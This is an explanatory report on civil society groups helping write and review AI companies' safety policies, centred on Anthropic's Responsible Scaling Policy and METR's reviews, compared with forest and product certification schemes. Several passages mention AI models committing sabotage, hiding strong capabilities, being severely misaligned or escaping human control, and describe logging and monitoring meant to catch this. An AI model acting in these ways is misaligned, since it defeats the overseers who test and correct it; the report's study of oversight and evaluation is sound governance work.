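# When civil society helps write AI companies' safety policies: influence, independence and the record of certification schemes

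## What does it mean for civil society to help write a company's safety policy?

An AI safety framework is a policy in which a company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it then applies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that published such frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and lawmakers increasingly base reporting requirements on them. Civil society organisations (non-profit bodies independent of government and business, such as campaign groups, research institutes, unions and charities) have advised on some of the frameworks, and some of the same organisations now assess the companies' safety claims.

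The best-documented case involves Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for "substantial advice and collaboration" on the commitments. In the announcement, Anthropic also credited METR with originating the broader framework that had inspired its own.

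By 2026 METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. A risk report is a company's written argument about how much danger its models pose and why. In its February report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) responded in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Its reviewers found that a survey of how staff used the model offered little evidence, partly because the sample was too small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to that of an employee, making METR an embedded evaluator.

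The May review can be read as tough criticism from people who understand the subject unusually well, or as the work of a former adviser who faults the reasoning but accepts the answer. There are few other cases in AI to compare it with, but there are many more in timber, fish, palm oil and clothing. Companies and NGOs (the usual name for civil society organisations in that field) have written standards for these goods together for about thirty years, long enough for researchers to see what became of the standards and of the NGOs.

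### Inside a safety framework

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The policy has four capability thresholds. One covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that could replace the rare experts a team would need to design new ones. The third covers AI systems with so much trust and access that they could commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth covers automated research and development, the subject of METR's May review.

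For now Anthropic applies that last threshold to AI research only. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI advances by two years' normal progress in one year and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (nine times nine) for the pace to double.

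Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it collects evidence and presents its argument in a risk report every three to six months. The section on misaligned models in its August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed, which has four supporting claims. An outside reviewer therefore has to judge a long argument without a fixed standard for passing.

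The safeguards are set out in two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for suspicious conduct by people or models. The other lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could not get much help from the models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry column if other developers don't, because it thinks a careful company that stopped while others carried on might leave the world less safe.

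Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the risk report. Anthropic commits to a full outside review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, though the trust can request one at any time. Outside reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of the report and publish their opinion, but they cannot stop a release.

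### From the forest to the label

A certification scheme is a voluntary system in which a standard-setter writes and revises a standard, auditors check producers against it, and producers that pass may use a label. One standard-setter is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose standard describes what counts as environmentally and socially responsible forest management. The FSC is a multi-stakeholder initiative, meaning that companies and civil society organisations govern the standard together.

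A forest owner who wants the label hires an auditing firm. Its auditors check the forest against the standard, demand corrections where it falls short, issue a certificate if it passes and return every year. Sawmills and furniture makers also need certificates, to ensure that certified wood isn't mixed with other wood. Each business pays its auditor and an annual fee to the FSC. In return, it can put the label on its products and sell to buyers who insist on it. Such buyers can matter a great deal. *Sustainability Standards* (Lambin and Thorlakson, 2018) describes how LEED, a certification programme for buildings, gave credit for FSC wood and no other forest label, which helped the FSC outcompete schemes friendlier to the timber industry.

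Other schemes divide the work differently. Lambin and Thorlakson sort voluntary standards by who sets them and who checks them. The Rainforest Alliance, an NGO, sets its own. A group of companies sets GlobalGAP, a farming standard, and Unilever wrote a code for its own suppliers. The checker may be the company itself (first party), somebody connected with it (second party) or an independent body (third party). By this classification, Anthropic's framework is much closer to Unilever's code than to the FSC. The company writes the rules, can change them with its board's approval, and decides whether it has met them. This seriously limits the comparison, because NGOs won much of what they have won in certification through votes, and no NGO has a vote on Anthropic's policy.

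An AI evaluator also has less to check against than a forest auditor, who can go and see whether loggers left a protected stream alone. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

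The certification record is still the best available evidence on joint rule-writing, partly because it includes rival schemes that researchers can compare. The same kind of forest can be certified under the FSC or the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, which began as a more flexible scheme that was friendlier to industry. The schemes are also large enough to matter. Lambin and Thorlakson report that at least a tenth of the world's production area for coffee, cocoa, tea and palm oil was certified.

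### How deep the involvement goes

"Helping to write the policy" covers very different kinds of work. The least involved is commenting on a draft whose structure the company has already chosen. The organisation sends comments, and the company decides which to adopt. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for this kind of feedback on its risk reports.

Private advice goes further because it can reach a company before it makes its main choices, but outsiders cannot see what the adviser asked for or what the company refused. METR offers to support companies that are working on frameworks and has published example drafts, which it warns are illustrations, not recommendations. It also keeps an index of companies' published policies and notes that listing a policy is not an endorsement.

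Co-authorship means helping to draft the content. The NGOs that worked with growers and buyers to write the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil's standard were co-authors. It is hard to tell whether ARC Evals was one in 2023, because the "advice and collaboration" that Anthropic acknowledged could mean a few long conversations or whole paragraphs of text.

Unlike an adviser, an organisation with a vote in the governing body has a formal say over the next revision as well as the present one. The FSC divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting weight, so the timber companies cannot change the rules by themselves. But voting members also share responsibility for the body's decisions, including those they opposed.

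Evaluating compliance comes last because it ties the organisation most closely to the company's daily work, though an evaluator may not have helped write the rules. The evaluation can be narrow or broad. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual review of whether it followed its own main procedures. That review does not cover whether the results were safe, but METR's reviews do.

### Independent of what?

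People who argue about whether METR is independent often mean different things by "independent". The debate involves four kinds of independence, and an organisation can have one but lack another.

Financial independence means that the organisation's income does not depend on the company it judges. METR is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies. Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, instead generally asks the companies to pay a market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* sets out the safeguards. Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from evaluations of that company.

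Organisational independence is control over one's own agenda, staff and publications. It depends more on the terms of each engagement than on the budget. When METR staff reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed the veto and stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that the reviewers' conclusions had not changed. METR had better terms a few weeks later for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers if it did. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

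Evaluators are socially independent if they have no friendships, romances, shared homes or career hopes that would give them a personal reason to avoid a harsh verdict. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the rules for financial auditors applied. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. This objection is about organisational independence, and would apply even if nobody at METR knew anybody at Anthropic.

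Freedom from self-review means not having to judge work that one helped to produce. Even without financial or personal ties, a person who helped to choose a threshold may find it hard to see that it was wrong. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers cover the other kinds of independence fairly well, but they do not mention reviewers who helped to write the policy. They exclude organisations with a financial stake in Anthropic and reviewers with family or romantic ties to anyone there, and they warn against teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic likewise asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

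METR's case probably involves less self-review than the bare facts suggest, because Anthropic's own staff wrote the risk reports and the company has revised the policy many times since 2023. Self-review would be a bigger problem if someone asked METR whether tying safeguards to measured capabilities was sound, since METR says it prototyped that approach.

### Two claims, not one

In this report, influence means a difference in the company's rules or conduct that would not exist without the organisation's involvement. A thank-you note from the company shows that it listened, but is not enough to show influence, because the company might have written the same rules anyway.

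Capture and co-optation both describe influence running the other way, and they are often confused. Capture means that a rule-maker or overseer serves the interests of those it is meant to constrain, as when an auditing firm goes easy on foresters for fear of losing their fees. Co-optation means that a company includes its critics and they soften, but the company doesn't change its conduct to match. For example, a timber company has co-opted a campaign group if the group joins its advisory panel and falls silent while the logging continues. Silence after the logging stops may only mean that the group has nothing left to object to.

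Legitimacy means that the people affected by a rule accept a body's right to make it. A company may gain legitimacy from a respected NGO's name even if the NGO changed nothing in the policy, which is one reason critics distrust these arrangements.

The supposed trade-off between influence and independence consists of two claims that researchers can test separately. The strictness claim is that rules written with civil society are stricter than the same company or industry would otherwise have accepted, in the issues they cover, how binding they are and the level of performance they require. The softening claim is that organisations that help write the rules later criticise the company less than they otherwise would have for the same conduct.

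Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose an NGO wins a ban on logging old forests during the drafting, then uses its knowledge of the rule to expose companies that break it. The rules have become stricter, and the NGO has not softened its criticism. Now suppose a company shows a group its finished draft and makes only a trivial change, and the group withholds criticism in the hope that the company will listen more next year. The group has softened without making the policy any stricter. There is a trade-off to weigh only if both claims hold.

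Neither claim is easy to test. Companies that invite NGOs to help may already have been more willing than their rivals to accept strict rules, and NGOs that accept may have been milder from the start. Criticism may also move from press releases into private meetings, where researchers can't count it. The result can also depend on the measure used. METR's May review looks severe if scored by what it said about Anthropic's reasoning, but mild if scored by whether METR accepted the conclusion.

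## Why would influence cost independence, and why might it not?

An organisation that helps a company write its rules usually gets benefits in return, most obviously access, that it could lose by criticising the company in public. AI evaluators depend heavily on access because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, they need both the developer's models and its permission to assess the risks. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection (a "safe harbour") for people who test AI models in the public interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which control the terms whether they invite the evaluator or pay it. Such a company can discourage criticism without making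 threats, because the evaluator knows the company decides whether it will see the next model.

Money has a similar effect, sometimes even on people whose employers take none from the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it, so they could lose money by writing a damning report.

Confidentiality agreements can silence even a group that isn't afraid to speak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to its policy work, funding and relationships with AI companies as well as to unreleased models. METR may therefore know things about a company's policy that it cannot publish, and readers can't tell what is missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators and developers may disagree about how to reconcile confidentiality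 with duties to disclose and whistleblowers' rights.

Friendship and a shared outlook are harder to detect. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, a book about how governments supervise business, suggest that one reason officials go easy on firms is that most people dislike conflict at work. They cite Robert Kagan's study of the American wage and price freeze of 1971. Applicants who made their case in person were twice as likely to get an accommodating answer as those who wrote in, whether they came from small businesses, giant corporations or unions. Kagan thought that meeting an applicant made officials consider whether the decision was fair and what it would cost. Some of this leniency probably led to better decisions.

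Helping to write a policy can also make a group less likely to criticize it. A group that has told its donors that a policy is a breakthrough will find it embarrassing to call the policy a failure two years later. It may also miss the failure because it is reviewing its own work. Financial auditing has rules against such self-review, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar ones for AI, including limits on the other services an auditor may provide to the company it audits.

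### Why a partner might be a better critic

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is keeping its word. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a nursing home that agrees to stop serving cold food. The government inspector visits once a year, but the residents eat there every day, so the residents' council is in the best position to notice if the home starts serving cold food again. An AI evaluator who reads a company's internal messages has a similar advantage over one who reads only its press releases.

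Criticism from a partner may also be harder to ignore than criticism from an outsider. A company that has publicly thanked an organisation for its advice can't easily dismiss that organisation as ignorant or hostile. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that disapproval is more effective when it comes from somebody whose opinion the offender respects, while distant condemnation tends to produce anger and resistance.

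Finally, a partner can leave. The animal rights group PETA worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, then ended the truce in 2009 because the two disagreed about how to slaughter chickens, and launched a campaign against the company's image called "McCruelty". The threat of such a break gives a group leverage while it is still a partner, provided the company believes the group could afford to leave, and a group that gets half its budget from the partnership probably couldn't.

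### When is it worth publishing?

A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a group has a critical finding. Publishing it would bring a benefit B, measured in whatever the group cares about, such as safer models or its own reputation. Access to the company is worth V a year, and there is a probability p that publication ends the access from next year onwards. The group values each year at d times the year before, so next year's access is worth d·V today, the following year's d²·V, and so on. All future access adds up to d·V/(1−d), and the group gains by publishing if

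B > p·d·V/(1−d)

With d = 0.9, future access is worth nine times V. If V = 10 and p = 0.3, the threshold is 0.3 × 90 = 27. If the company offers better access, so that V = 20, the threshold doubles to 54. If a contract also guarantees the right to publish and cuts p to 0.05, the threshold falls to 9, a third of the original, even though V has doubled.

Access may also raise B, because a documented finding does more good than a suspicion. Suppose an outsider who suspects poor security would gain 20 by publishing, while an insider with the documents would gain 60. The insider would publish even at a threshold of 54. But the same insider would drop a lesser complaint worth 20, which an outsider would publish because they have no access to lose. In this example, access suppresses the smaller criticisms, but the biggest one is still published, with better evidence.

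The result also depends on how long the group expects the relationship to last. If it thinks the arrangement may end soon and d is only 0.5, the threshold at V = 20 and p = 0.3 drops from 54 to 6. A group on a one-off project therefore has much less reason to hold back criticism.

Some activists would publish whatever the consequences, so the calculation doesn't apply to them. A company that knows this about them may never invite them in.

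### Tripartism: adding a third party

Government inspectors face the same difficulty with long relationships. An inspector who deals with one factory for years can work out sensible solutions with its managers, but is also easier to win over or bribe. Agencies often rotate inspectors to prevent this, but then lose the cooperation too. *Tripartism* (1991), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, instead proposes adding a public interest group, such as a union or an environmental organisation, to the relationship between regulator and firm. They developed the idea further in *Responsive Regulation*.

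They start from a pollution game devised by the political scientist John Scholz. A firm can cooperate with the purpose of the rules or evade them, and an agency can be flexible or insist on every detail. Each combination of choices results in a yearly amount of sulphur removed and a yearly cost to the firm.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2m | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4m |
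| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1m | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3m |

Whether or not the other side cooperates, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict. If they meet only once, they end up with 75 tons and a $3 million bill, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million. If they meet repeatedly, each can start by cooperating and then retaliate if the other does not, a strategy known as tit for tat. Cooperation can then last, as long as the firm believes that the agency will retaliate.

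Capture destroys that belief. Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as the weight an agency gives to the firm's interests, from zero (no capture) to one (the agency cares about nothing else). Suppose that removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public. Getting strict with an evading firm then gains the public $1 million and costs the firm $2 million. An agency that gives the firm's interests a weight of more than one third will let the evasion pass.

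The same sympathy also has a benefit, because an agency that cares about a firm's costs will stop making pointless demands when the firm is already cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture and want to keep it, but they want to prevent agencies from tolerating cheating.

Under tripartism, the group gets access to all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiating table and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. If a captured regulator ignores evasion, the group can see this from the files and sue. The firm therefore gains nothing by winning over the regulator unless it also wins over every group with these rights. If there are four groups, each as expensive to capture as the regulator, the total cost is five times that of capturing the regulator alone. If one group turns out to be incorruptible, the firm has wasted what it spent on the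 regulator and the other groups.

But a firm can capture a group by the same means it would use to capture a regulator. The group's leaders can also put other interests ahead of their members', for example by using the job to start a political career. Ayres and Braithwaite want the group's position to be contestable rather than have another body watch the group, since that body would need watching too. They take the idea of contestability from economics. A market with only one or two sellers can still have low prices if the sellers fear that a rival will enter. Likewise, a group has reason to stay honest if other groups can compete for its seat and its own members can replace its leaders. This works only if members and rivals can find out what deals the group has made.

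The Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which one of the two men led in the early 1980s, had representatives on about fifty committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew the federation might still step in. *Tripartism* also reports an objection by Ross Cheit, a scholar of safety standards, who thought that what matters is who takes part, not who could. The objection seems particularly strong for AI, where few organisations could do METR's work at short notice.

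In the theory, a group can soften its criticism without having been captured. A group without information can't tell whether a firm is cooperating or cheating. In the pollution game, strictness removes more sulphur in either case, so an uninformed group does best by always attacking. Once it has the files, it can leave the cooperating firms alone and attack only the cheats, so it will criticise less than before.

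Ayres and Braithwaite present their case as purely theoretical, and the evidence they cite is mixed. Scholz studied 34 American states and found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. However, he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may have caused those complaints. Studies of joint safety committees suggested that weak or apathetic worker representatives were a bigger problem than zealous ones. In one committee, a superintendent announced decisions on disputed points without giving reasons. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, objects that they underrate the subtle influence of interest groups. The legal scholar Reiss (2012) argues that closeness between regulators and industry sometimes serves the public, and that when it does is an empirical question.

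The theory also needs adapting before it is much use for understanding co-authorship. Ayres and Braithwaite designed the simple version, in which only one group takes part, for enforcing existing laws, and thought that writing rules would require wider participation. Organisations that advise AI companies lack much of the power that the theory depends on. They see only what the company agrees to show them, and they generally can't sue it for breaking its own policy.

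### Private politics: moderates need radicals

David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, studies disputes that the two sides handle without legislatures or courts, so his work applies more closely to voluntary safety policies. He introduced the term "private politics" for such disputes in *Private Politics* (2003). Typically, activists who have failed to get a law passed put pressure on a company directly.

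*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) describes a campaign as a demand, a reward for meeting it and a threat of harm for refusing. The company gives in if meeting the demand costs no more than the combined value of the reward and the avoided harm. If a seal of approval is worth $20 to the company and a hostile campaign would cost it $30, the activist can demand changes costing up to $50. The company must believe that the activist will carry out the threat if it refuses and hold back if it agrees. Some restraint towards a company that has changed its conduct is therefore part of what the activist offers.

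Companies prefer moderate partners partly for their expertise and endorsement. Wal-Mart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005 to reduce its environmental damage, and two years later the group opened an office in Wal-Mart's home town. Moderates may also be easier to satisfy. In Baron's theory in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016), companies have to change more to forestall radical activists than moderate ones. Some of a company's other critics may also back off if it has a respected partner.

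The protection a company gains from working with a civil society group depends on the threat from other critics. Baron (2012), in *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, imagines several companies competing for a moderate partner while a radical group threatens whichever company is left without one. The greater the threat, the harder the companies compete and the more the partner can demand. Staples, the office supplies chain, agreed to work with Greenpeace on monitoring a paper supplier's pledge to protect forests. Meanwhile, the Rainforest Action Network, a more confrontational group, protested in Staples shops. Its protests made Greenpeace a more attractive partner and so strengthened Greenpeace's bargaining position.

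Baron, Neale and Rao turned this into an online experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016). Some participants played two companies that tracked internet users, and others played a moderate or a radical privacy group. The moderate group's seal was worth $20 to a company. The radical group campaigned against the company that the moderate group didn't choose, and spending $10, $20 or $30 on the campaign did $30, $45 or $52 of harm. A company that was sure the best offer would win should have been willing to give up $50, $65 or $72 of revenue to protect privacy, compared with only $20 if there were no radical group.

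The moderate could also give the radicals money, and every $10 it gave cost it $12 in future work. The first $10 raised the highest sensible offer by $15, so it was worth giving. The second raised it by only $7, so it wasn't worth giving unless the moderate also cared about the extra $7 that the radicals would win from their own target. In the experiment, offers rose with the threatened harm but stayed below the theoretical maximum, and the moderates gave money to the radicals. The experiment was meant to measure how people behave in these roles, and it can't show how often real campaign groups do the same.

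It also showed a bias that is relevant to AI. One of the two companies already had a basic privacy policy. When that company offered less than its rival, 53% of the moderates still chose it. The radicals favoured it too, threatening it with about $8 to $12 less harm on average. Some of this may be sensible, since a company with a record of protecting privacy may be more likely to keep a promise. But the bias suggests an organisation with no money, access or friendships at stake could still demand less from an AI company that has a good reputation.

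If Baron is right, a partner can get a lot from a company without criticising it, as long as others keep campaigning against the company. His theory supports the strictness claim more than the softening claim, because the partner's power comes from that outside campaign. The danger is that the partner's endorsement weakens the campaign, or that every credible critic agrees to become a partner too. In the experiment's terms, a company facing $45 of harm would cut its best offer from $65 to $20 if the campaign ended.

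### Telling silence from better aim

After a civil society group partners with a company, it may criticise less because access has silenced it, or because it is better informed and has stopped attacking companies for things they didn't do. Counting its critical statements before and after the partnership begins would not distinguish between these explanations. Researchers therefore need to hold the company's conduct constant, ideally by comparing how the group responds to a partner and a non-partner that break the same rule in the same way. If the group condemns only the non-partner, despite having equally good evidence about both, access or loyalty is the likely reason.

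The timing of a group's criticism is also evidence. A group that fears losing access should go quiet when its agreement is up for renewal, or shortly before it expects to see a new model, and speak up more once a contract protects its right to publish. If access mainly makes criticism better informed, those dates should matter little. The criticism should contain facts that no outsider could have known, and later evidence should support it more often than it supports outsiders' complaints.

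The criticisms a group leaves out can show which kind of pressure it is under. A group worried about losing access would drop minor complaints about every part of the policy. A group with a self-review problem would be as tough as any other on most of the policy, but gentler on the parts it helped write.

Departures may provide the best evidence, because a group that has left no longer has any access to lose. If it then publishes problems it had known about for years, the partnership was keeping it quiet, though the reason may have been a confidentiality agreement rather than fear of losing access. If it leaves as soon as the company breaks a commitment, and it explains exactly what happened, its threat to leave was real.

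## Do standards written with NGOs demand more of companies?

Certification allows a partial test of whether standards written with NGOs are stricter, because industry associations have often set up their own schemes alongside those founded by NGOs. The associations' rules give some idea of what companies would have written without the NGOs. In American forestry, the national forest and paper association founded the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as an alternative to the FSC that was friendlier to industry. Together, the two schemes regulate about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland.

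Researchers have disagreed about whether rival certification schemes weaken or strengthen each other's standards. In *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2020) traced much of the disagreement to scholars measuring "stringency" in different ways.

### Scope, prescriptiveness and performance level

Judge-Lord and colleagues distinguish three measures. Scope is the range of issues a standard addresses. Prescriptiveness is how binding its requirements on an issue are for the company. Performance level is how much the standard demands, such as how wide a strip of trees loggers must leave beside a stream.

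They judge how prescriptive a requirement is by whether the company must comply or may use its discretion, and whether it must achieve a result or only follow a procedure, such as writing a plan. They call any discretionary requirement flexible, a mandatory procedure somewhat prescriptive, and a mandatory result the most prescriptive.

Suppose four standards all mention streams. The first encourages forest owners to think about water quality, the second requires them to write a stream protection plan, the third bans logging within 10 metres of the water, and the fourth bans it within 30 metres. All four have the same scope on this issue. The two bans are the most prescriptive, and they differ only in performance level. An NGO that got streams into the first standard could truthfully report that the standard now covered them, even though it would not require forest owners to do anything.

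Performance levels are the hardest to combine across issues, because a limit on clearcuts and a rule about wages have no common unit. Judge-Lord and colleagues therefore counted scope and prescriptiveness across 48 social and environmental issues, and compared most performance levels in words. Clearcuts are one of the few issues with simple numbers. In an undated article, BuildingGreen, which favours the FSC, put the average allowable clearcut at about 40 acres under the FSC and 120 acres under the SFI.

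### Two labels for American timber

The FSC's American standard and the SFI's covered a similar range of issues, and neither range changed much between 2008 and 2016. Counting topics alone would make it seem that the NGOs had achieved little.

The FSC's rules bind companies more tightly than the SFI's. On Indigenous peoples' rights, Judge-Lord and colleagues summarise one of the FSC's requirements as "Free, prior, and informed consent on public and private lands" and the SFI's as "A written policy acknowledging a commitment to recognize and respect rights." A company can satisfy the SFI with a written statement, but under the FSC it needs the agreement of the people affected. The FSC also forbids owners to convert forest to other uses, except in limited areas where conservation clearly benefits, while the SFI had no specific policy on this.

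The SFI was more prescriptive on a few issues, including worker training, research, public education and using more of each felled tree. Companies might do some of these things anyway, since a sawmill that wastes less wood makes more money. Others, such as improving the public's opinion of logging, help the whole industry but aren't worth it for one company to fund alone. An industry association is evidently willing to write binding rules when its members gain from them. The FSC's additional requirements were more likely to cost companies money.

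Most of the changes came when both schemes revised their standards in 2010. The table counts how prescriptiveness changed on the 48 issues.

| Change in prescriptiveness | Issues in 2010 | Issues in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap widened because one standard rose and the other stayed put or rose less | 18 | 0 |
| Gap widened because one rose and the other fell | 3 | 0 |
| Both rose together | 3 | 0 |
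| Gap narrowed because the weaker standard rose | 1 | 3 |
| Gap narrowed because the stricter standard fell | 2 | 0 |
| Neither changed | 21 | 45 |

Most of the widening in 2010 came from the FSC, which tightened its rules on clearcutting, plantations, species at risk, soil, protected areas and other ecological matters, and went further than the SFI on streams. The SFI tightened its rules on using felled trees, educating the public and training workers. Both added requirements on carbon, management planning and public reporting. The FSC also caught up with the SFI on "continual improvement" of harvesting.

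The FSC removed some requirements that its founders' side favored, on community benefits and land tenure, which brought it closer to the SFI. In 2015 only the SFI changed, tightening its rules on chemicals, plantations and harvesting on tribal land. Those changes probably cost the industry something.

Judge-Lord and colleagues found that prescriptiveness was "upwardly divergent", meaning that both schemes became stricter, but the FSC did so faster and mostly on different subjects. The schemes tightened their rules together on three issues, as expected in a race to the top. There was no issue on which both schemes loosened their rules, as expected if they were in a race to the bottom to attract members.

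Internationally, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) tightened its rules slightly faster than the FSC tightened its global standard between 2008 and 2015, and came to cover a similar range of issues. But the FSC's standard remained more prescriptive, especially on ecology.

This is fairly good evidence that standards written with NGOs are stricter, but the SFI is an imperfect stand-in for what the industry would write by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* describes both American schemes as multi-stakeholder programmes that negotiate between environmental, social and economic interests. Both involve other groups in some way, so the comparison is between schemes with different founders and backers. The SFI may also address some issues only because the FSC did so first, in which case the gap between the two understates how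 much the NGOs achieved.

Rules that look binding can also leave room for interpretation. *Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S.* reports interviews with nearly two dozen timberland owners, managers and auditors about the FSC, the SFI and a third scheme. It found some criteria ambiguous, particularly the FSC's, and concluded that American forest owners had wide latitude in planning how to manage their land. Judge-Lord and colleagues chose not to study auditing and enforcement, so their results show what the schemes require, not whether companies comply.

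### What happens when anyone can comment?

Standard-setters commonly publish a draft and invite comments from anyone, usually for about 60 days. Supporters hope that wider input will produce stricter rules. Van der Ven's *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (2022) tested this idea on 7,945 comments from eight consultations by six standard-setters, on products from farmed trout to jewellery.

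Two research assistants sorted the comments by main purpose, such as strengthening, weakening or clarifying a rule. They then checked the next version of the standard and recorded a change if the part the commenter had discussed contained marked edits, or new wording that matched the comment or preserved its whole meaning. When both assistants coded the same 794 comments, their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This method can show that a change followed a comment, but the standard-setter may already have been planning it.

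Companies and industry associations wrote 39% of the comments and NGOs 11%. Another 40% were anonymous, so industry wrote about two thirds of the comments that van der Ven could attribute. Only 7.8% of all comments led to a change. This understates how responsive standard-setters were, because about 3,200 comments simply approved of the draft. Excluding those, about 13% led to a change.

Commenters asked for weaker rules 845 times, and a change followed in 240 cases (28.4%). They asked for stronger rules 519 times, and a change followed in 42 cases (8.1%). (One of the article's tables gives the totals as 605 and 477, apparently because it leaves out comments that led to a change.) Standard-setters therefore made nearly six changes toward weaker rules for every one toward stronger rules.

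NGOs sought stronger rules in 122 comments and weaker ones in 80. Companies sought stronger rules in 147, but they wrote over three times as many comments overall as the NGOs did. Van der Ven points out that a company may want a stricter standard if it already meets the requirement and its competitors don't. One commenter from the jewellery industry wanted tougher rules against buying from unregistered small-scale miners, which would presumably have raised costs for smaller rivals.

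Van der Ven also ran a regression to separate the effect of who commented from the effect of what they asked for, allowing for some consultations producing more changes than others. In all five versions of the model, NGO comments were neither significantly more nor less likely to lead to a change. Company comments were less likely to do so, except when they asked for weaker rules. The odds of leading to a change were about eight times as high for comments asking for weaker rules as for other comments, whoever wrote them.

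The negative result for companies probably doesn't mean that standard-setters were resisting them. More than half of the companies' comments only expressed approval, so they couldn't lead to a change, and none of the models accounted for this. The exception for weakening requests is also shaky, because adding it to the model barely improved the fit. The simple comparison of 28.4% with 8.1% is more informative than either result.

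Standard-setters have a reason to accept requests for weaker rules, because they need producers to join and many depend on the fees that businesses pay to use the label. Such requests can also be reasonable, as when a small farm asks for relief from paperwork that protects nobody. Small and medium-sized businesses were somewhat more likely than others to get a change, and about half of their successful comments sought a weaker rule.

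One consultation, by the Sustainable Agriculture Network, received 6,844 of the comments (86%), and the other seven received 1,101. The exact percentages therefore mostly reflect that one consultation. But requests for weaker rules were the most successful kind for five of the six standard-setters, so the pattern is not limited to it.

A weakened draft can also be stricter than the standard it replaces. For example, a scheme that requires farms to cut pesticide use by 20% might propose raising this to 50%, then settle on 40% after growers complain. In van der Ven's data, this would count as growers succeeding in weakening the standard, even though the required cut had doubled.

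The most important limitation is that commenting on a draft differs from helping to write it. Van der Ven acknowledges that the draft probably reflects informal influence that the data cannot show. An NGO that spent a year helping to write the draft might have little to add during the 60-day consultation, and would then appear to have had no influence.

### What the founders wanted

Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2017), in *The institutional design of ecolabels*, compared a much larger group of schemes, 189 environmental labels, by type of sponsor. Of these, 117 had independent sponsors (NGOs and standard-setting bodies not affiliated with industry), 41 had industry sponsors and 31 had government sponsors. About 62% of the independent labels required products to improve over time, compared with 44% of the industry labels, and 64% required audits by an outside body, compared with 49% of the industry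 labels.

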